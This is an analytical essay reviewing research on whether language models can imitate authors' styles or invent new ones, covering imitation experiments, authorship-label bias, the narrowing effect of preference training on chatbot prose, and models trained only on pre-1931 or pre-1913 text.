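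Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors*, tested six newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked the models to imitate 100 people who had written Amazon reviews in a consistent style. Each model received samples of a person's reviews, sometimes with detailed advice about which features of style to copy. The researchers scored the results with a program that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its author's style. They compared two texts by the cosine distance between their lists, which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Two reviews by the same person were about 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people about 0.37. An imitation counted as successful if it came within about 0.26 of the original.

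Most of the models were bad at imitation. Their texts mostly remained distinct in style from those of the people they were supposed to imitate, which suggests that each model's favourite words and phrases showed through. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than people repeat themselves. This is a problem for any test that rewards closeness to an original, because the easiest way to score well is to copy, and a human writer who pasted in some of Rushdie's own sentences would probably score well too.

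The people whose own reviews were most alike were the easiest to imitate. Whether their style was unusual made no reliable difference. Reviewers are a hard test in one respect, because a model probably has little of their writing to draw on beyond the samples, whereas its training data may include all of Dickens. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) cites earlier research in which models reproduced the obvious features of literary styles but struggled with the subtler styles of writing outside literature. The results for reviewers therefore can't be applied directly to novelists. The review test also involved no fine-tuning.

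An excerpt of 450 words also gives a model little opportunity to make storytelling mistakes. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared stories of about 5,000 words and could usually tell machine-written stories from human ones by plot, characters and handling of time alone, even after the prose was edited to hide its style. An author's way of writing includes these features as well as sentences, so a model could imitate a page of an author successfully and still fail at a whole story.

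### The poetry experiment of 2024

The contest with trained writers followed a cruder experiment that newspapers reported widely. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, chose five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet. They kept the first five results for each poet, without selecting for quality.

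In the first part of the experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half by a named poet and half by ChatGPT, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below chance, and were more likely to think a person had written ChatGPT's poems than the named poet's. In the second part, 696 people rated ten of the poems for overall quality and for features such as rhythm, beauty and wit. ChatGPT's poems scored higher on thirteen of the fourteen scales, with no significant difference on the other, originality.

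Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. Readers assumed a machine would write worse poems, so they thought the ones they liked were human and mistook difficult passages in the real poems for a machine's nonsense. About 90 per cent of the people in the first part of the study read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience did no better.

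In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that, apart from the sonnets imitating Shakespeare, the poems were nothing like the poets' styles. Whitman is famous for long unrhymed lines, but ChatGPT's versions of him rhyme in four-line stanzas. The imitations had some of the right mood, with a cheerful Whitman and an angry Plath, as if their writer had read a one-sentence summary of each poet. One of the "Chaucer" poems was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

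Davis also found that the poems were easy to tell apart. He attributed a poem to ChatGPT if it was a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule was right for about 88 per cent of the poems in each group. "Indistinguishable" in the paper's title therefore describes the readers' performance rather than the poems' similarity. Davis expects people would do much better after seeing a few examples of each kind, though he didn't test this.

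Later evidence partly supports him. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people read pairs of texts, one by a person and one by AI, and found the human text easier to read only about 30 per cent of the time. They also tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. People who got feedback after each guess made this mistake less often, but still made it.

The poetry experiment is weak evidence about imitation. Two-thirds of the people in the first part didn't know their assigned poet at all, so they could hardly say whether a poem sounded like Whitman. ChatGPT passed as a human poet, but not as any particular one. The contest with trained writers is much stronger evidence, because readers who judged style had the author's own passage in front of them.

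### How labels change readers' judgements

Porter and Machery also told some people that poets had written all ten poems, and others that AI had. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale, or about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.51). The difference between the poems themselves was larger, with ChatGPT's scoring 1.05 points higher than the poets' (d = 0.67).

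Ratings of originality depended much more on who readers thought had written the poems than on who actually had. ChatGPT's poems and the poets' differed by only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. But people who believed that AI had written the poems rated them 0.70 points lower than people who believed that poets had (d = 0.48). A reader's opinion that a machine's poem is unoriginal may therefore depend more on what they know about its source than on its words. This is a good reason to hide the author's identity when asking readers whether a style seems new.

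In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), the texts were versions of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 different ways. The experiment used 30 of these styles. People chose between Queneau's version, in translation, and one by GPT-4, and for some of them the labels were the wrong way round. They chose GPT-4's version more often when it carried Queneau's label. The effect was 0.277 on Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

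h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

If people chose GPT-4's version half the time on average, an h of 0.277 would mean that they chose it about 43 per cent of the time with the correct label and 57 per cent with the wrong one. When AI models judged the writing, h was 0.703, which on the same assumption would mean a rise from about 33 to 67 per cent. The models were therefore more biased in favour of human authors than people, so researchers who use them to judge writing have even more reason to remove the labels.

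The AI label doesn't always make work seem less original. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a study of works that people had supposedly made with AI's help. The larger the AI's supposed role, the more original people found the work, but the less deep, authentic and attractive. Perhaps people expect a machine's poem in somebody else's style to be derivative, but its pictures to be strange.

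All these experiments used short texts by models that are now old, and most readers had no reason to care about the supposed author. Someone who has followed a novelist for twenty years might react more strongly to learning that a machine had written the latest book. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their study can't show whether readers would still prefer the fine-tuned model's writing if they knew a model had written it.

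### Preference, pastiche and invention

If readers prefer one excerpt to another without knowing where either came from, their preference is good evidence of quality for those readers. Other readers may disagree, as the trained writers and the general public did about the prompted models. People also had trouble judging unsigned poems long before computers could write any. Davis recalls an experiment, published by the critic I. A. Richards in 1929, in which students read poems without the authors' names. They were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne, and several praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes.

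Writing a good pastiche shows that a model can use an existing style well, not that it can invent a new one. A pastiche fails the distinctness part of the working test for a new style, and it fails more clearly the closer it comes to the style it imitates.

The contest could not have revealed a new style even if a model had produced one. Readers who judged style chose the excerpt closer to the original, so an excellent page in an unfamiliar style would have lost. Such a page could have won on quality, but the writers and models were not asked to write one.

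The same method could help test a style that a model seemed to have invented. Researchers could give trained writers twenty pages in that style, ask for another page, and see whether readers could pick it out from pages in other styles. If readers could, the style would be imitable, which is one of the conditions of the working test. The writers' attempts would also show which features they considered part of the style and which they ignored as accidental.

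### Learning by imitation

The strongest defense of language models is that human writers also learn by imitating others, often for years, before they develop a style of their own. Many original writers began with pastiche, so writing it doesn't show a lack of originality. The poet Majmudar (2024) asked ChatGPT for a poem in his style and thought the result was "not quite good" but certainly better than what he had written in his first year as a poet. Those early poems weren't evidence that he could never develop a style.

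Benjamin Franklin describes in his autobiography how he taught himself to write as a boy. He made brief notes on the meaning of each sentence in essays from *The Spectator*, a London periodical he admired. A few days later, he tried to write the essays again from his notes, then compared his versions with the originals and corrected his faults. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in almost the same way, with a summary in place of the notes and an algorithm to make the corrections. If Franklin's exercise counts as learning, it would be odd to call the model's training mere copying.

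But Franklin says he was pleased when he sometimes thought he had improved on the original in some small point. In fine-tuning, the penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the author's own word, so a better word counts as a mistake and training makes it less likely. Franklin also stopped imitating *The Spectator* and wrote for another sixty years about politics, electricity and his own life, with no original to check his work against. The fine-tuned models in the contest had no such second stage.

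Somebody could generate many pages, keep those that departed from the author's style in interesting ways, and train the model further on them. Moller thinks something would still be missing, because a model learns to continue a text and nobody ever tells it that a phrase is too grand. But people who rate a model's answers in preference training can mark down a grand phrase. The model then learns what the raters like, so a new style would emerge only if they rewarded writing unlike what they already knew.

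Human writers sometimes develop a style by trying to imitate another author and repeatedly failing in the same way. ChatGPT's failures in the poetry experiment were consistent too. Davis noticed that the imitations of any one poet closely resembled each other, and that all five of the T. S. Eliot poems contained the word "city" or "cityscape". But most of them also used short, regular rhyming lines, as thousands of earlier poets had, so the failures did not amount to a new style.

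## The common manner of chatbot prose

Many readers can recognise chatbot prose within a few sentences. If language models have already produced a new style, it is most likely this one, even though nobody set out to create it and many people dislike it. The illustrative passage below describes Daniel's walk home as a chatbot might.

> The last bus pulled away, its tail lights dissolving into the rain. Daniel stood in the shelter, his chest tightening, an unspoken ache settling beneath his ribs. It wasn't just a bus he had missed. It was a chance to be expected somewhere. By the bridge his shoes were soaked, yet he walked on, each step a quiet reminder that even the longest road leads home. In the kitchen, the light was still burning.

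The first two sentences contain three phrases built around "-ing" verbs. Daniel's feelings appear as sensations in his chest and ribs, and the narrator explains what the walk means. Researchers have measured all these habits.

### Grammar and favourite words

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the results with how the original texts continued. GPT-4o used clauses with present participles, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) about twice as often.

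GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. These words wouldn't stand out in some kinds of fiction, but GPT-4o used them in every genre. A classifier that used only 66 features of grammar and rhetoric misclassified 4 per cent of the machine texts as human.

### Repeated phrases

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) argues that chatbot prose feels flat because its phrases vary too little. Massaro compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir that Forrest Xiao assembled from ChatGPT's output in 2022, with a passage of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the autobiography of an American historian. Massaro also compared two collections of about eight million words each, one written by people and the other by various language models, and included Samuel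 Beckett's short prose work *Lessness* as an example of extreme repetition.

For each phrase length, the table shows the number of distinct phrases in a text divided by the total number of phrases. A text with ten four-word phrases, two of them identical, would score 0.9.

| Text | Two-word phrases | Four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| *The Education of Henry Adams* | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| *The Inner Life of an AI* | 0.36 | 0.76 |
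| Large human collection | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Large machine collection | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| *Lessness* | 0.27 | 0.42 |

ChatGPT's memoir contains "as an AI" 110 times, "I began to" more than fifty times and "despite these challenges" sixteen times. In Adams's book, the most common three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. In the large collections, the models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people wrote it 870 times. Longer texts repeat phrases more, so the counts from the books should not be compared with those from the collections.

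Comparing a chatbot's memoir from 2022 with a classic is hardly fair. The large collections allow a better comparison, though some of the repetition in the machine-written text may come from giving several models the same prompts.

Massaro also claims that a writer with fewer phrases can express fewer ideas. This treats different wording as different meaning, which Massaro admits is a coarse assumption. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found almost the opposite in Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data. Across sixteen stories generated from the same prompt, chatbot training made the wording more varied but the content more alike.

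Beckett's *Lessness* is also a problem for the word "non-style", because it repeats itself far more than the chatbot texts and nobody would say that Beckett had no style. Massaro accepts that repetition can be effective when a writer uses it well, so the objection is really that chatbots use it badly. The counts are good evidence that the chatbots' manner is narrow, but not that they lack a style.

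### How chatbots tell stories

Russell and colleagues looked for the chatbot manner in storytelling instead of wording. They took 10,272 short stories from published anthologies and had a language model write a prompt based on the premise of each. They then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, this gave them six versions of each story, or 61,608 in all after 24 refusals by the models.

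Another model compared outlines of 600 further stories and proposed questions that might separate the human versions from the machine ones, such as how often the story jumps in time. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story. Its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240. Some of the largest differences were:

| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
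|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |
| Addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% |

Russell and colleagues trained a classifier on the 257 questions that had nothing to do with style. It scored 93.2 per cent on macro-F1, which weights human and machine stories equally, so a program can't do well by calling every story machine-written. Adding the questions about style raised the score only to 96.0. With just thirty questions about storytelling, the score was 84.8.

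In another test, Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other common faults, using examples from professional writers. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. This is not surprising, because the rewriting left the plots alone, but it means that a story can still be identified as a chatbot's after its sentences have been cleaned up. The test covered only one model editing its own work.

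The human stories also differed more from one another. Among the six versions of a story, the human one had the most unusual combination of features 58 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because the human writers invented their stories while the models expanded a short premise that probably left out most of the original's subplots and named books.

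### Base models and chatbots

Developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chatbot by training it further, first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences or on tasks with checkable results. Most of the chatbot manner seems to come from this later training. Reinhart and colleagues compared base and chatbot versions of Llama 3. The base versions used most grammatical features about as often as people did, while the chatbot versions had the same noun-heavy manner as GPT-4o. The larger chatbots were no closer to human style than the smaller ones.

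Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on sixteen models in English and Czech. They scored each text on several dimensions of style, such as whether it is personal and conversational or dense with information. For each dimension, they calculated

b = average difference between the human and machine continuations / standard error

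The standard error is based on how much the human texts change between their first and second halves. A score near zero means the model's continuations are, on average, close to the human ones on that dimension. The researchers then combined each model's scores into one distance, the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style, differing from it overall about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. Most models made the prose denser with information and spelled out references that a human writer would have left to the situation. The models were much worse at matching human style in Czech. Changing the temperature did not systematically change the style, as one would expect if the habits come from how the model ranks words.

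The instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation also affect its style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long set of instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its English prose was closer to GPT-4o's than to the prose GPT-3.5 wrote with a short instruction. This fits the blogger Domenic's view of ChatGPT as one character that a model can play.

An average can mislead, though, because a base model that strays from human style in opposite directions may still be close to it on average. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how much style varied from story to story. They used four versions of a larger Olmo model, saved at different stages of training, to continue stories from *The New Yorker* and two collections of less professional fiction.

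With the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human writers'. After training on example answers, it varied 0.85 times as much, and after preference training, about half as much. The finished model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection a story came from. The human collections were up to 0.61 apart on the researchers' measure of distance between styles, but the finished model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart.

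A classifier found conflict in about 47 per cent of the base model's sentences, 20 per cent of the human ones and only 7.5 per cent of the finished model's. Training arguably toned down an overwrought model, as a good editor would, but it went too far. Li and colleagues also point out that human editors had worked on the *New Yorker* stories, and that the finished model's style was furthest from those. They did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

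### How preference training narrows style

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score called a reward. The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ stands for the original probabilities and π for the new ones. The KL divergence measures the distance between them as the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new model's output, and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

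To find the best probabilities, we set the derivative of this expression to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives

ln π = ln π₀ + r/β + a constant

The best policy is therefore proportional to the original probability times exp(r/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. The formula is older than language models, and physicists call the same form the Boltzmann distribution, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

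Suppose a base model can begin a story in three ways, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β at 0.25, the calculation is:

| Opening | Base probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 29.7, gives the new probabilities. Opening A was less than twice as likely as B before training and is now about twelve times as likely. A heavier penalty would preserve more variety. With β at 1, the probabilities would be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

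The result is a compromise between reward and penalty. A model that always chose A would receive the full reward of 1 but lose 0.17 to the penalty, leaving 0.83. The base model would receive 0.65 with no penalty. The probabilities in the table score 0.85, higher than both.

Small preferences can have large effects. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one of them, the usual method raises its reward above the other's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two words were equally likely to start with and β is 0.1, the preferred word ends up with a 98 per cent probability.

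Raters do seem to have such preferences. Juzek and Ward (2025) imitated the rating process in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* and found that people systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain words. A rater comparing two answers cannot see that the same word appears in thousands of others.

Unlike temperature, preference training can change which option is most likely. If the rewards in the table were reversed, C would rise from 0.2 to 0.80. Training can therefore turn a rare way of writing into a model's usual one.

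In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a total of 20,000 stories, using simple requests such as "Write a story". About 88 per cent of the stories contained at least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the name "Elias". Lighthouses appeared in half of them. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels, and it was also rare in web text.

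Even in the chatbot training data of Olmo 3, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from those stories and leaves harmless ones, such as those about lighthouse keepers, but they haven't tested this. Although lighthouses are subject matter rather than style, their frequency in the models' stories is still good evidence against the idea, which Chiang shares, that a model by default writes the average of its training data.

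The formula gives the ideal result of one kind of training, so it doesn't explain the whole manner. Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same stages of training with different data. A version that first learned from the answers of only two other models lost 62 per cent of its variety of meaning at that stage, before preference training. A version with more mixed examples lost 38 per cent at that stage and another 23 per cent in preference training.

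Other results are less clear. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence between four base models and their chatbot versions. But a study of only four pairs could easily miss a real increase, and in one pair measured divergence rose more than tenfold. Training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a small Llama base model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and its chatbot version used none in about 9,000. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of human texts, whether the model started with too little variety or too much. The common manner is therefore a result of how developers have trained chatbots so far.

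### Whether writers judge only the narrowed versions

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who was generating fiction with GPT-3 in 2020, argues in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that people mistake the effects of chatbot training for the limits of language models. He agrees that chatbots write badly and finds their "chipper clever tone" and constant antitheses exhausting. But a bad story sets only a lower bound on what the underlying model can do.

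As evidence, he says his GPT-3 stories from 2020 still read well, although GPT-4 is far better at programming. He also thinks ChatGPT's habit of rhyming comes largely from its training, though he says researchers have blamed language models in general. The rhyming Whitman imitations in the 2024 poetry experiment fit his explanation.

Branwen's argument is sound, though limited. In the formula, exp(r/β) is never zero, so anyone who can find the right prompt or retrain the model can still get the disfavoured openings. The contest with trained writers is strong evidence for his view. Fine-tuning on only a few books reversed those writers' preference for the human excerpts, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

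Later evidence shows that chatbot training can improve writing as well as make it dull. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that sixteen stories by the base version of Olmo 3 contained about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with 2.6 for the chatbots. But the chatbots' stories beat the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a chatbot that may be biased towards chatbot prose, and the researchers ran the base model at a lower temperature than its makers recommend. Even so, such a lopsided result suggests that the narrowing removes a lot of bad writing.

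No number of bad pages could refute the claim that a model can do better, and the claim is vague about how much better. The tests of base models measured how well the models continued texts in existing styles, so they don't show that a base model can already write in a new one. Branwen expects the improvement to come from a new base model combined with a new way of searching its output for unusual writing.

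### Distinctness and consistency

Under the working test, a manner counts as a new style if it is distinct, consistent, imitable and valued by some readers. The chatbot manner is easy to distinguish from most human writing, and it is consistent, since a chatbot brings the same habits to a news report, a film script and a story about a lighthouse.

It is less clear whether chatbots share one style or have several. When Gupta and Ishihara plotted six models' imitations of Amazon reviewers by style, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Milička and colleagues call such individual styles "aidiolects", after "idiolect", the linguistic term for one person's way of using language. In Russell and colleagues' study, GPT used gossip to drive the plot more than the other models did, and the events in Claude's stories escalated the least. But when the study's classifier mistook one source for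 another, it mostly confused the models with each other, which suggests that their distinct styles also have much in common.

The individual features of this prose are old. Academic writers use plenty of nominalisations, and sentimental novelists have long liked words such as "palpable". If anything is new, it is the combination of these features and its use for every subject. But these studies compared the models mostly with recent texts, so some forgotten writer of sermons or advertisements may have written in much the same way.

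### The spread of chatbot words

Words associated with a chatbot can become more common even if people aren't imitating it. *llm style*, Reinhart's annotated list of research, describes a study of 4,820 reports by British psychology students. Eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025. Some of the students may have just pasted in ChatGPT's text.

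Larger studies have the same problem, because they show how far the manner has spread but not whether people have learned it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that using language models makes people's writing styles more alike. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model's help contained about half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone.

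Unscripted speech is better evidence, because speakers have to choose their own words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of spontaneous podcast conversation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release, and used it to estimate how often people would have said the word if ChatGPT had not been released.

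In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to about 15 per cent below the expected level, after it became known as a sign of machine writing. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than expected.

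The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern.

Yakura and colleagues make a good case that people pick up words from chatbots without meaning to. But "delve" is only one word, and a style also includes sentence forms and ways of telling a story. The manner is probably easy to parody because it is so regular, and a parodist could almost use Branwen's complaint about statements, negations and em dashes as instructions. A proper test would be to have writers produce whole pages in the manner and see whether readers thought a chatbot had written them.

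### Whether anybody values it

Some readers like individual pieces of chatbot prose. The raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment preferred texts containing the overused words. In the contest with trained writers, general readers slightly preferred the prompted models' excerpts to the human ones. These preferences may be enough to meet the value condition. But readers may have liked how clear or polished the excerpts were without liking the manner itself.

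Readers may also enjoy the manner at first but tire of it after seeing it many times. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A blind comparison of two pages can't detect this repetition across many texts. The decline in the use of "delve" suggests that some people avoid a chatbot's words once they recognise them. The trained writers in the contest also tended to dislike machine-like excerpts.

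### A style that nobody aimed at

Raters chose between answers, and developers chose the training data and the size of the penalty, but none of them was trying to create a literary manner. A style arguably requires a writer who keeps some features and drops others for the sake of the whole. On that view, the chatbot manner is a collection of side effects, and Massaro's term "non-style" is fair.

But people also have recognisable styles that nobody designed, such as legal prose. If a style is a recurring and recognisable way of writing, the chatbot manner is one, whatever its origin. An article in Scientific American says it matters whether chatbots merely average their training data or develop distinctive habits of their own. The lighthouse stories are good evidence that they develop habits, though mostly dull ones.

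Developers have since begun to change this manner deliberately. Yakura and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to the attention "delve" received, and that later versions of GPT used the word less than people do. Russell and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 also uses far fewer em dashes than earlier versions. This is a little like a writer revising a style, except that people at the company choose the changes, and they have mostly removed habits that readers complained about.

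## Models trained only on old books

Commercial language models have learned from most of the last century's literature, so when one writes a page in an apparently new style, the style may come from a book the judges haven't read. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before a known break in style and see whether it could make a similar break. One candidate is modernism, the movement that broke with nineteenth-century ways of writing. Its landmarks include James Joyce's novel *Ulysses* and T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, both published in 1922. Several models of roughly the right kind now exist, but there seems to be no published experiment testing whether one can invent a literary style.

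### Talkie, Machina Mirabilis and their relatives

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

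Researchers have mostly used Talkie and smaller models like it to test forecasting and programming. Talkie was worse at predicting short descriptions of historical events if the events happened after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s. When the researchers put a few computer programs in the prompt, models trained on pre-1931 text sometimes wrote correct new ones, but these were only single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions. One of their examples is the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the Xerox machine.

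Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, is about discoveries in physics. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. The standard version was trained on about 22 billion tokens, and the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that these include some text from after 1900. Hla therefore trained another version only on pre-1900 text, added more physics text from the same period, and planned a final stage of training aimed at discovery. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text that ends just before Einstein published his theory of special relativity.

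Neither project's main model is ideal for testing whether a model could invent modernism. Talkie's training period includes 1922, when *Ulysses* and *The Waste Land* were published, so it may have learned from them. GPT-1900's training data ends early enough, but the model is small. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a better candidate, TypewriterLM, trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard Library's digitised books. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes another, GPT-1914, a small prototype trained on books from 1880 to 1914.

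| Model | Dates of training text | Tokens of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1914 | 1880–1914 | 26.5 billion | 0.8 billion |
| GPT-1900 (standard version) | mostly before 1900 | 22 billion | 3.3 billion |
| GPT-1905 | before 1905 | 40 billion | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 54 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Talkie | before 1931 | 260 billion | 13 billion |

Even a 1913 cutoff is a little late. Gertrude Stein's *Three Lives* came out in 1909, and by 1913 Ezra Pound was publishing very short poems without rhyme or regular metre. An experimenter could remove such works by hand or limit the test to what came after them.

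### Keeping later text out

Filtering by date doesn't remove all modern text, because old books come with modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps, and catalogues contain mistakes. Levine and colleagues wrote a program that looks for n-grams too modern for a document's supposed date, but it missed some modern text. An early version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation, and the finished model has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations.

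Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to the way libraries date periodicals. One leak concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and the other the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. A catalogue may record only the year a journal began, so every later issue passes the filter. This would be a serious problem in a test of modernism, because much of the movement first appeared in magazines. For example, *The Dial* printed *The Waste Land* in November 1922 but had started in 1880, so a catalogue might date that issue to 1880.

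The problem is worse in Chinese, where collections often give no dates at all. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model only on text written before 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign name. Liu then used a modern language model to redate the books and trained a new model on 12,262 of them. A later check still found at least four books from after 1840. All the text also has modern punctuation, which is part of its style but was added by twentieth-century editors.

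Chat training can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues first taught Talkie to answer questions using material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude rate its answers, and after this stage an earlier version wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if its words came from one pre-1913 passage or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The base models are still the safest choice for a test of style, since preference training also makes a model's writing less varied.

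### Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1913

Historical models would be unnecessary if a modern model could, when asked, write as though the last hundred years hadn't happened. To test this, Underwood and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then estimated when each continuation was written, using a program they had trained on American texts from 1810 to 2009.

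The estimated dates for the real passages and for GPT-1914's continuations peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's peaked in the twenty-first. The researchers compared the spread of dates using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the real passages was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example in the prompt. With twenty examples, GPT-4o's rose to 0.350, so the extra examples didn't help.

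Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on about two thousand passages from the period, the output of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, differed from the real books by only 0.002. But the dating program probably relied on crude signs of age, so the researchers also asked people. They chose 250 passages on subjects about which views have since changed, such as beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus, and sunrise on the moon, which a writer in 1913 imagined as colourful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on some of these passages and had it answer questions based on the others.

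Experts first judged the answers one at a time and found this very hard. They agreed 79 per cent of the time, and some had to look up what people believed in 1914. The researchers then showed other experts four answers to the same question and asked which was real. Experts guessing at random would pick each source 25 per cent of the time.

| Source of the answer | Chosen as the real one |
|---|---|
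| GPT-4o mini | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |

The experts chose the real passage just over half the time, nearly twice as often as they chose the fine-tuned model's, which accounted for most of their errors. The test covered only 149 choices. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation of the past may require training on old text from the start. A simpler reason to train this way, when testing for invention, is that a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini can imitate the prose of 1913 while still drawing on everything it learned about Joyce.

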